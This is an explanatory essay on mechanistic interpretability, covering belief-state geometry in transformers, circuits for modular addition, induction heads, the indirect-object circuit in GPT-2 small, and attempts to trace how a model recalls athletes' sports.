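The same argument works if we replace "apple" with all the preceding tokens. A transformer with the minimum loss gives each possible next token its true probability in that context. This fully describes its outputs, but two networks with the same outputs could still work in entirely different ways.

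### Beliefs about a hidden process

Researchers have sometimes derived a prediction about a network's interior too. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) began with text generated by a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. One of their examples repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a coin flip, which might produce 011010011. An observer who sees only the digits and joins at an unknown point doesn't know which of the three steps comes next. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities that each step is next, initially one third each.

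Every digit changes these probabilities. If the current belief is the row vector $\eta$ and the next token is $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where entry $i,j$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule. If the first digit is 0, the fixed 0 is twice as likely to have produced it as the coin flip, so the belief becomes two thirds that a fixed 1 comes next and one third that a fixed 0 does.

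Two belief states can give the same next-token prediction. After "01", the next digit is the coin flip. After "10", it is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. The chance of a 0 is one half in both cases. But if a 0 follows, the next digit is certain to be 0 after "010" and 1 after "100", so a predictor that had merged the two states could not predict that digit reliably.

A recurrent network passes a single state from each token to the next, so to reach the lowest loss it must keep in that state all the information from earlier tokens that helps predict the whole future. This is a mathematical result in computational mechanics, the theory of optimal prediction that Shai and colleagues used. They acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens at every position, so it could in principle work out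 that information again when it needs it. They still hypothesised that the belief state would be present at each position, somewhere across the layers of the residual stream.

For their main test, they used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. They trained a transformer with four layers, one head per layer, a 64-dimensional stream and a context of ten tokens. They then used linear regression to fit a map $b \approx Wa + c$ from the activations $a$ in the final stream to the beliefs $b$. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The result held when they fitted the map to 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point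 at the triangle's centre. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture and the random initial weights had not produced it.

The fractal doesn't show whether the network represents beliefs or next-token probabilities, because in Mess3 each is a linear function of the other and linear regression can't distinguish them. Shai and colleagues ran a better test on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the beliefs ($R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched those between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). But the regression found this geometry only in the joined activations of all the layers, not in any single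 layer.

The loss doesn't require the geometry to be linear either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the random-bit process perfectly but doesn't represent its beliefs linearly. So the linear form reflects what gradient descent tends to find.

The prediction also doesn't depend much on the transformer's own equations. Shai and colleagues expected other architectures to develop the same geometry, and they cite later work that found it in recurrent networks. The prediction does depend on knowing the process that generated the data, which is not part of the design. Nobody knows the hidden process behind English text. It would also have far more states than a residual stream has dimensions, so a language model could at best hold a compressed version of the beliefs.

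*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) adds the architecture to the explanation by interpreting attention as moving information within the space of beliefs to build the final geometry. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the framework to whether transformers represent the parts of a process separately, and derives the geometry to look for in each case. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) instead changes the training, so that the transformer learns belief states by also predicting its own next hidden state.

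*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to ordinary language models. The researchers gave six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, sequences of 20,000 letters, each generated by one of 40 hidden Markov processes. They designed 30 of the processes themselves, so those are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear maps fitted to activations from the last 5,000 positions recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ of between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. In two of the four families of process, the activations gave a better estimate of the beliefs than the true next-token probabilities could. When the researchers shifted the activations at the last ten positions towards those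 of a different belief, the models' predictions moved to match it. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

Some of the match may have a simpler cause. For three of the four example processes, the regression also did surprisingly well on activations from sequences with no memory, where each letter was independent of the others. Balcells and colleagues also selected processes that the models could predict well. Their edits changed the next-token probabilities along with the rest of the belief, so part of the effect may have come from those probabilities alone. They knew from the theory what to look for, but it didn't guarantee that they would find it, because the models had learned from ordinary text, and a low loss on ordinary text doesn't require good predictions of artificial strings of F, Q and V.

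### Adding on a clock

Researchers can test whether the loss and the architecture determine a network's algorithm by training small networks on a task that several algorithms can solve perfectly. They often use modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Hours on a clock are added this way, with 12 as the fixed number, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

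Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement called grokking. A network that had memorised its examples and one that had learned to add could therefore have almost the same training loss. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the two solutions as different families of circuits for the same task. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, grokking did not occur without regularisation. Their main model used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and is part of the training procedure but not of the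 cross-entropy loss.

They worked out how the final network adds. A 12-hour clock has smaller numbers and works the same way. Place each number on a circle, 30 degrees apart, so that 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The embedding gives each number's cosine and sine: $(0.5, -0.87)$ for 10 and $(0, 1)$ for 3. The attention and MLP layers combine these according to the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,\qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta,$$

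which give $(0.87, 0.5)$, the point at 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The score for each candidate answer $c$ is the cosine of the angle between this point and $c$. It is 1 for the correct answer, 0.87 for its neighbours and −1 for 7, on the opposite side.

A gap of 0.13 between the right answer and its neighbours is small, and it would be far smaller on a circle of 113 numbers, so the network used five circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order. The correct answer scores highly on all five, while a wrong answer that scores highly on one scores badly on another. A formula using only these five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it.

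Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and reported that a slight change to the network leads to a different method. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one in which every attention weight was the same, whatever the input. Both networks got every sum right and arranged the numbers in circles, but the network with constant attention appeared to use a method they called the Pizza. This method averages the positions of the two numbers, which gives a point inside the circle, and uses the direction of that point to find the answer. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, point out that a person could do the same by hand, cutting the circle into labelled slices, finding the midpoint between two numbers and reading off the label of its slice.

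On the 12-hour clock, the two methods produce these points:

| Sum | Answer | Clock: angle and distance from centre | Pizza: angle and distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 30°, 1 | 15°, 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 30°, 1 | 195°, 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 30°, 1 | 15°, 0.26 |
| 3 + 9 | 0 | 0°, 1 | none, 0 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 300°, 1 | none, 0 |

With the Pizza method, all pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, at 15 and 195 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, the position of the answer. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle because their midpoint is always the centre, whether the pair is 3 and 9 or 2 and 8. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Zhong and colleagues' network used several circles, which avoided this problem. Its accuracy was 33 per cent with one circle and 91 per cent with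 three.

The weakness near opposite points also shows in the scores. For a circle with angular step $w$, the two methods give answer $c$ the scores

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

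Knowing the architecture helps explain why the methods differ. The Clock needs to multiply two quantities that depend on the input, which ordinary attention does when it multiplies attention weights by values. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which two neurons that set negative inputs to zero can compute, since $|x| = \max(x,0)+\max(-x,0)$. When Zhong and colleagues trained networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary, they found a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as they increased the share of ordinary attention. Wider networks switched at a higher share. But only about a third of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained.

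Other researchers dispute that these are two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the network combines the groups to find the one number they have in common. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally. They examined Zhong and colleagues' own Clock network and found that the inputs to its neurons formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza network, as if it too had added the two positions. They also compared hundreds of trained networks and found the two kinds of attention almost indistinguishable. A network without attention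 that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus (a doughnut shape).

Zhong and colleagues had nevertheless measured clear differences between their two example networks. In the Pizza network, small changes to either input's embedding affected the scores in nearly the same way. The similarity was 99 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in the Clock network. Part of the disagreement is about how different two computations must be to count as different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues compare the variations to two programs that run the same search with different data structures. If they are right, the task determines the general plan, but a researcher reading the weights still has to find out how a particular network carries it out.

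The circles were also hard to predict from the loss. Neural collapse, a theory about how classifiers arrange their classes late in training, predicts that a network with 59 possible answers will spread them over 58 dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks that learn modular addition settle on a two-dimensional circle instead. Circles are also not unique to transformers trained with cross-entropy. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that learned to add pictures of numbers, and it too combined periodic features using trigonometric identities. The circles more likely come from the repeating structure of the task than from the architecture or the loss.

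Researchers could predict more once they had seen what the networks learn. McCracken and colleagues assumed that neurons respond in waves, an assumption that came from examining earlier networks. They then proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a clear margin between right and wrong answers grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their trained networks followed this pattern.

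### Likely answers and later training

For large language models, the loss has been a better guide to behaviour than to mechanism. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues predicted that a system trained to guess the next word in internet text would make fewer mistakes when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. One such task is decoding a message in which each letter has been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet, since the same rule applies to every message. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one.

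This prediction applies to imperfect networks and doesn't quite follow from the lowest possible loss. A perfect predictor would recognise the cipher and give the correct decoding nearly all the probability, however odd the message. If a network recovers the letters with some uncertainty, its best guess combines that evidence with how common each candidate sentence is, so it can choose a common sentence over the correct one.

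McCoy and colleagues did not need GPT-4's weights to make the prediction, but their results could not show how the model decodes messages. It might shift each letter and then correct the result towards familiar phrases, or it might recognise the encoded forms of common words without applying the shift. Either method would produce more errors on unlikely messages. Someone would have to look inside the model to tell which one it uses.

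By the time of these tests, predicting text was no longer GPT-4's only training. Developers usually follow pretraining with post-training, in which the model learns from example conversations and then from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, people or programs score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common version maximises the average reward $r(y)$ of an answer $y$, minus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the pretrained probability of the answer and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives it a probability

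$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the pretrained model gives one answer a probability of 8 per cent and another 2 per cent, the second earns 2 more points of reward, and $\beta$ is 1. The odds change from 4:1 for the first answer to nearly 2:1 for the second. Anyone who knows the reward can calculate this, but companies often publish neither the reward nor the mixture of tasks they train on. Outsiders then know the loss from the first stage of training but not what the finished model was optimised to do.

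The arguments about bigrams and belief states therefore apply most directly to pretrained models, which some developers release separately. Researchers can still measure cross-entropy on any model whose probabilities are available, and they use it to detect the jump in in-context learning when induction heads form, or to score single connections. But they can no longer assume that training pushed the finished model towards the lowest cross-entropy.

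An answer's pretrained probability remains a factor in the formula, so some preference for likely text should survive post-training. McCoy and colleagues found such a preference in a 2024 follow-up on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers. o1 did much better than earlier models on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it still made fewer mistakes and used fewer reasoning tokens when the answer was likely text. OpenAI has not published o1's full training objective, so outsiders can't check whether the formula explains why the preference survived.

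## Circuits traced in small language models

A circuit is a set of components and connections in a trained transformer that together produce a particular behaviour. By tracing circuits, researchers have explained almost completely how very small models continue a repeated sequence, and much of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. They failed to explain how a larger model recalls which sport an athlete plays.

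### Continuing a repeated sequence

Suppose a text contains the meaningless sequence "lamp green coat", and "lamp" appears again many words later. "Green" is a good guess for the next word because it followed "lamp" before. An induction head makes this prediction using information from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The previous-token head attends from "green" back to "lamp" and records in the residual stream at "green" that the preceding word was "lamp". At the second "lamp", the induction head attends to "green" because that position records "lamp" as the preceding word, and the head's OV circuit raises the score of "green".

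The attention formula explains why this takes two attention layers. Let $e_{\text{lamp}}$ and $e_{\text{green}}$ be the starting vectors of the two words. For a head in the first layer, the attention score from the second "lamp" to "green" is, apart from scaling,

$$e_{\text{lamp}}^\top\, W_{QK}\; e_{\text{green}}.$$

This depends only on the two words and their positions, so it would be the same if "green" had followed "coat". Once a previous-token head has written to the stream at "green", the score in a later layer has an extra term:

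$$e_{\text{lamp}}^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\; e_{\text{lamp}}.$$

One term in the later head's attention score compares the current word with the word before "green". If that term is large when the two words match and small otherwise, the head can continue any repeated sequence, even one that never occurred in training. This is called K-composition because the earlier head's output changes the later head's keys.

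Elhage and colleagues found induction heads by examining a trained model, although they could have worked all this out on paper. They measured which heads composed in their two-layer model and saw that several second-layer heads read from a single first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token. The attention patterns on a paragraph of *Harry Potter* suggested what the second-layer heads did. To test the idea, they gave the model a string of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and the heads still attended to the token that came next in the pattern. They also checked the weights and found that the matrices for matching and copying had mostly positive eigenvalues in every induction head. This was a real test because they had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition, which could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

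Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of one in GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream. An earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one in its query, and so attends to the token after that copy. The transformer's equations allow both mechanisms, so researchers have to examine the model to learn which one it uses.

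### From copying to in-context learning

Language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts because they can use what came before. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most of this in-context learning in transformers of every size. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because reading the weights of large models with MLP layers was too difficult.

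Some of Olsson and colleagues' evidence concerns timing. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same period, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in units of the loss, meaning that by then the model gave the actual token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. Neither change happened in one-layer models. Changes in the prediction of individual words also fit. The models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. However, this may have been when the models first learned to combine heads at all, which would have made other mechanisms possible too. Olsson and colleagues also had only about 15 snapshots of training for the large models.

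They ran a stronger test by changing the design. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the preceding token, and a standard transformer can only supply it through an earlier head. They therefore let each head mix neighbouring keys directly:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. Nobody could have designed this experiment without knowing how a head computes its attention, and the outcome was a prediction about training that came true.

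The most direct evidence came from ablation, which means removing a component and measuring what changes. When the researchers removed individual heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning turned out to come from induction heads. Ablations in small models with MLP layers also showed that induction heads contribute, but only suggested that they account for most of the effect. There were no ablations of the full-scale models. For those, Olsson and colleagues had the timing, a smaller effect of the changed keys, and a few examples of heads that did more than copy. One induction head in the 13-billion-parameter model followed matching words between English, French and German versions of a sentence. They graded their own evidence as follows:

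| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had to learn artificial token sequences from the context. When the output of every induction head was set to zero, the two smaller models' performance fell to chance, and the largest model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is causal evidence that induction heads matter in ordinary language models with MLP layers, but it covers only one artificial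 task, not in-context learning in general.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, come closer to deriving the circuit from the design. For a minimal copying task and a modified transformer, they prove that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head, and the time it took to appear grew with the square of the context length. But they chose the task and the architecture with induction heads already in mind.

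### Choosing between two names

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) sought to explain how in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They call the task indirect object identification, and a person could solve it by discarding any name that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

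The researchers measured how this difference changed when they interfered with the model. In activation patching, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one component's output with its output on another sentence, here one with three unrelated names. If the difference shrank, the component carried information about the names, and the model was using that information. But this didn't show whether the component affected the prediction directly or through later heads.

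Path patching separates these routes by testing the connection from one head, the sender, to one receiver, such as the queries of a later head. It takes four runs:

1. Record every activation on the original sentence.
2. Record every activation on the sentence with unrelated names.
3. Run the original sentence again with all heads held at their original outputs, except the sender, which gets its output from the other sentence. Record the input that now reaches the receiver.
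4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded one, and let the rest of the model respond normally.

Someone could do activation patching with no more knowledge of the design than a list of places to interfere. Path patching makes more use of it. Researchers need to know that heads communicate only through the stream, and that a head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. Wang and colleagues started at the prediction and worked backwards, asking at each step which earlier heads affected the ones they had already found. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads:

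| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
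| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | varies | takes over when name movers are missing |

"Interpretability in the Wild" could partly use the weights to check that the name movers copy names. It multiplied the residual stream at a name by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, and ranked the resulting tokens. For all three name movers, the original name was among the top five more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

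The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) were harder to interpret. They could be passing on the name "John", the position where it first appeared, or both. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one kind of information pointed to the wrong person. When the name information was wrong, the score difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77. When the position information was wrong, it fell to −0.99, which means "John" now scored higher than the correct name. The model therefore relies more on the position than on the name. The induction heads help to produce this position information, although they had become known for copying the next token, so knowing what a kind of head does in one circuit was not enough to predict its role in another.

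### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested whether these 26 heads explain the behaviour by switching off all the others. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its average output, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over sentences with the same wording but unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but preserves the grammar.

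They then applied three criteria. Write $F$ for the average score difference, $M$ for the model and $C$ for the circuit.

Faithfulness requires $|F(M)-F(C)|$ to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's score difference.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For any set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

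should be small. A circuit that leaves out a spare mechanism fails this test, because the model still works after the damage and the circuit doesn't. The circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some where the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what the circuit was missing.

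Minimality requires each head to affect the score difference once some other set of heads has been removed. Every head passed, though removing some of them changed the difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was even closer to the full model on faithfulness, with a gap of 0.1, but it failed more of the completeness tests. A circuit can therefore reproduce the model's behaviour closely and still leave out parts that matter.

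When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, called backup heads, made up for them. Someone relying on simple ablation might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test this. The transformer's design does limit the possible explanations, because only heads in layers after a name mover can change their output in response to its removal. Two of the backup heads are in the same layer as two of the name movers and read the residual stream before any name mover has written to it. Their outputs therefore can't change, although the final layer normalisation may give them more weight.

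The circuit contains only attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running during these tests. The 87 per cent was therefore achieved by 26 heads together with 12 intact MLP layers. Removing only the first MLP layer made the model prefer the wrong name. Removing any one of the other 11 made little difference, but removing all 11 together brought the score difference to −1.1. The researchers left the role of the MLP layers for later work.

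Their explanation, that the model finds the right name by detecting the repeated one, did predict that repeating both names would confuse it. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 23 per cent. With an extra mention of John instead, it fell to 0.4 per cent. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

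### One task, several circuits

Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 sentence templates, so their circuit describes what the model does across all of them. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced a way to trace a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) improved this method. Both versions are designed to identify the information that made a head attend where it did.

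They start from the QK matrix. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, its singular value decomposition:

$$W_{QK}=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j=\sum_k (x_i^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_j).$$

Each part $k$ acts as a channel that multiplies how strongly the stream at the current position points along $u_k$ by how strongly the stream at the other position points along $v_k$. Because the stream is a sum, the attention score splits exactly into contributions from each earlier component through each channel. The 2026 method removes the most important contributions one at a time until the head's attention to the chosen token drops below a threshold. It recalculates all the attention weights at each step, because softmax makes each token's weight depend on the scores of the others. It then repeats the process for the earlier heads that supplied the removed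 contributions.

For the two-name task in GPT-2 small, the average circuit had 85 components and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 using the 2025 method. It overlapped heavily with circuits that other researchers found by patching. But the circuits for different prompts fell into groups. In GPT-2 small, the circuits depended strongly on which name came first, while in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they depended more on small changes of wording. When Franco and colleagues tried the task in four languages, the models used many of the same components but often passed different information between them. A single circuit for the task may therefore be an average of several mechanisms, and two transformers with much the same design can solve it differently.

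Wang and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in GPT-2 medium, where some of the heads that directly affected the answer didn't attend to either name.

The decomposition gives researchers directions but doesn't show what they represent. To find out, Franco and colleagues collected passages in which each signal was strong and had a language model write a short description. They counted a signal as interpretable if a second check matched the description to those passages more reliably than to random ones. By this standard, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. An MLP layer can also be the source of a signal, but the method explains attention and doesn't show how the MLP computed the signal.

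### Recalling an athlete's sport

In the 2023 post series *Fact Finding*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task they expected to be difficult. Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, can complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the player, so the model has to combine them and retrieve a fact it learned in training. The team expected the model to store such facts in superposition. They tested 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent.

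At first, the investigation went much like the one on GPT-2 small. Path patching showed that a few heads had most of the direct effect on the answer, and that these mainly attended from the end of the prompt to the last token of the athlete's name. The sport therefore had to be present there already. One head, number 20 in layer 16, was particularly important. The team multiplied its OV matrix by the unembedding vectors for the three sports and applied the result to the stream $x$ at the end of the name:

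$$\text{scores} = W_U^{\text{sports}}\; W_{OV}^{16,20}\; x .$$

This formula picked the right sport for 98 per cent of the athletes, without being fitted to any of them. The team knew from the transformer's design what a head computes, so they could take one matrix out of a large model and use it to read a fact from the stream.

They then applied the formula to earlier layers to see when the sport first became readable. By layer 6, it was correct for about 90 per cent of athletes. Neither the text before the name nor attention from layer 2 onwards made much difference. For athletes with a two-token name, the team could reduce the early part of the model to two steps. The first two layers add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname, and MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the sum into a sport. This simplified model was right for 86 per cent of these athletes.

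The second step has to be non-linear. If $f$ is any linear function of the sum, then

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan})+f(\text{Tim Duncan})=f(\text{Michael Duncan})+f(\text{Tim Jordan}).$$

Jordan and Duncan both played basketball. A linear "basketball" score that is high for both must also be high for at least one of the two invented people. By this point, the team had used the transformer's design to narrow the problem down to five layers with about 10,000 neurons each. They knew the equation, every weight, the inputs and the outputs of those layers.

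### Searching neuron by neuron

In a further post, Google DeepMind's team tested two explanations of how the neurons do this. In the simpler one, individual neurons detect complete names. If $m$ is 1 when the first name is Michael, $j$ is 1 when the surname is Jordan, and each is 0 otherwise, a neuron that computes $\max(0,\,m+j-1)$ is active only when both names match. It could then write everything the model had learned about Michael Jordan to the stream. One neuron could do this for several athletes.

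Several of this explanation's predictions were wrong. It predicted that the five layers work independently, but cutting the connections between them did considerable damage. It predicted that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, but across nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's importance for one fact was almost unrelated to its importance for another, except for one pair of facts that were both years. It also predicted that the neurons that directly affect the sport-reading head combine the two names themselves, but for the typical neuron, only about 23 per cent of the combining happened in its own activation function, and the rest happened in earlier layers.

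In the other explanation, early MLP layers would scramble each full name into a nearly unique code, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembled Michael Smith, and later layers would use the code to look up the sport. If so, the sport should be unreadable from the stream until those later layers. But a simple classifier the team trained on the stream improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A weaker version, in which early layers mostly scramble but also add some information about the sport, fits the results better. The team found this version very hard to test, because almost any result is compatible with it.

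They did find one meaningful neuron, in layer 5. It was usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and replacing its output with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on Wikipedia text, it also responded to the word "External" in "External links" and to part of "football goalkeeping", so it was probably polysemantic. The team stopped after six or seven months of full-time work. They recommended treating these early layers as a large lookup table and studying their output instead of how the lookup works.

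Lillicrap and Kording's argument left open that a network might store many unrelated facts but find them all by one simple method. Here, a team with full access looked for such a method and didn't find it. They may have missed it, since they studied only 1,500 facts among tens of thousands of neurons. But nobody can work out from Tim Duncan's name that he played basketball, so there was no reason to expect training to produce an orderly procedure.

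More recent results on neurons are more encouraging. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features learned by sparse autoencoders, and they built a method for tracing circuits through neurons. If so, researchers can often find a small set of neurons that matters for a given behaviour, but they may still be unable to explain how the weights into those neurons encode a thousand athletes.

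Even attention heads' part in recall can be more complicated than one head reading one answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms that each contribute to the correct answer, so finding one of them does not fully explain the recall.

### Finding a fact and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues question whether the best place to change a fact in a model is where the model stores it. Many studies have relied on this assumption and treated a successful edit as evidence that they had found the right location. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't show whether edits work better where the evidence of storage is stronger, whether that location is necessary, or whether another would have worked better.

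Researchers tested whether causal tracing, an established way of locating facts in a model, predicts which layer is best to edit. In causal tracing, they corrupt the model's representation of the subject, such as the Colosseum, then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see where this brings back the right answer. The results did not predict the best layer to edit. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a page of course notes, describes the criticism similarly and adds that edits to a single place often leave the change incomplete or alter things they shouldn't.

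The residual stream makes this less surprising. Later components read the sum of everything written so far, so an edit in one layer can add a vector that outweighs what another layer wrote, while the original fact remains in the weights. Causal tracing shows where restoring information is enough to recover an answer, but the transformer's equations don't require an edit to be made in the same place to change that answer.

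### Rules, facts and the choice of task

Researchers had the same kind of design knowledge in all of these cases, but it helped most where attention performed most of the computation. They can see which words a head draws on from its attention pattern, and what it adds to the prediction by multiplying its OV matrix by the unembedding. For an MLP layer, they know from the design how to calculate each neuron's output but have no comparable way to see what the output means. In the athlete case, knowing the design helped researchers find the right five layers, but only that.

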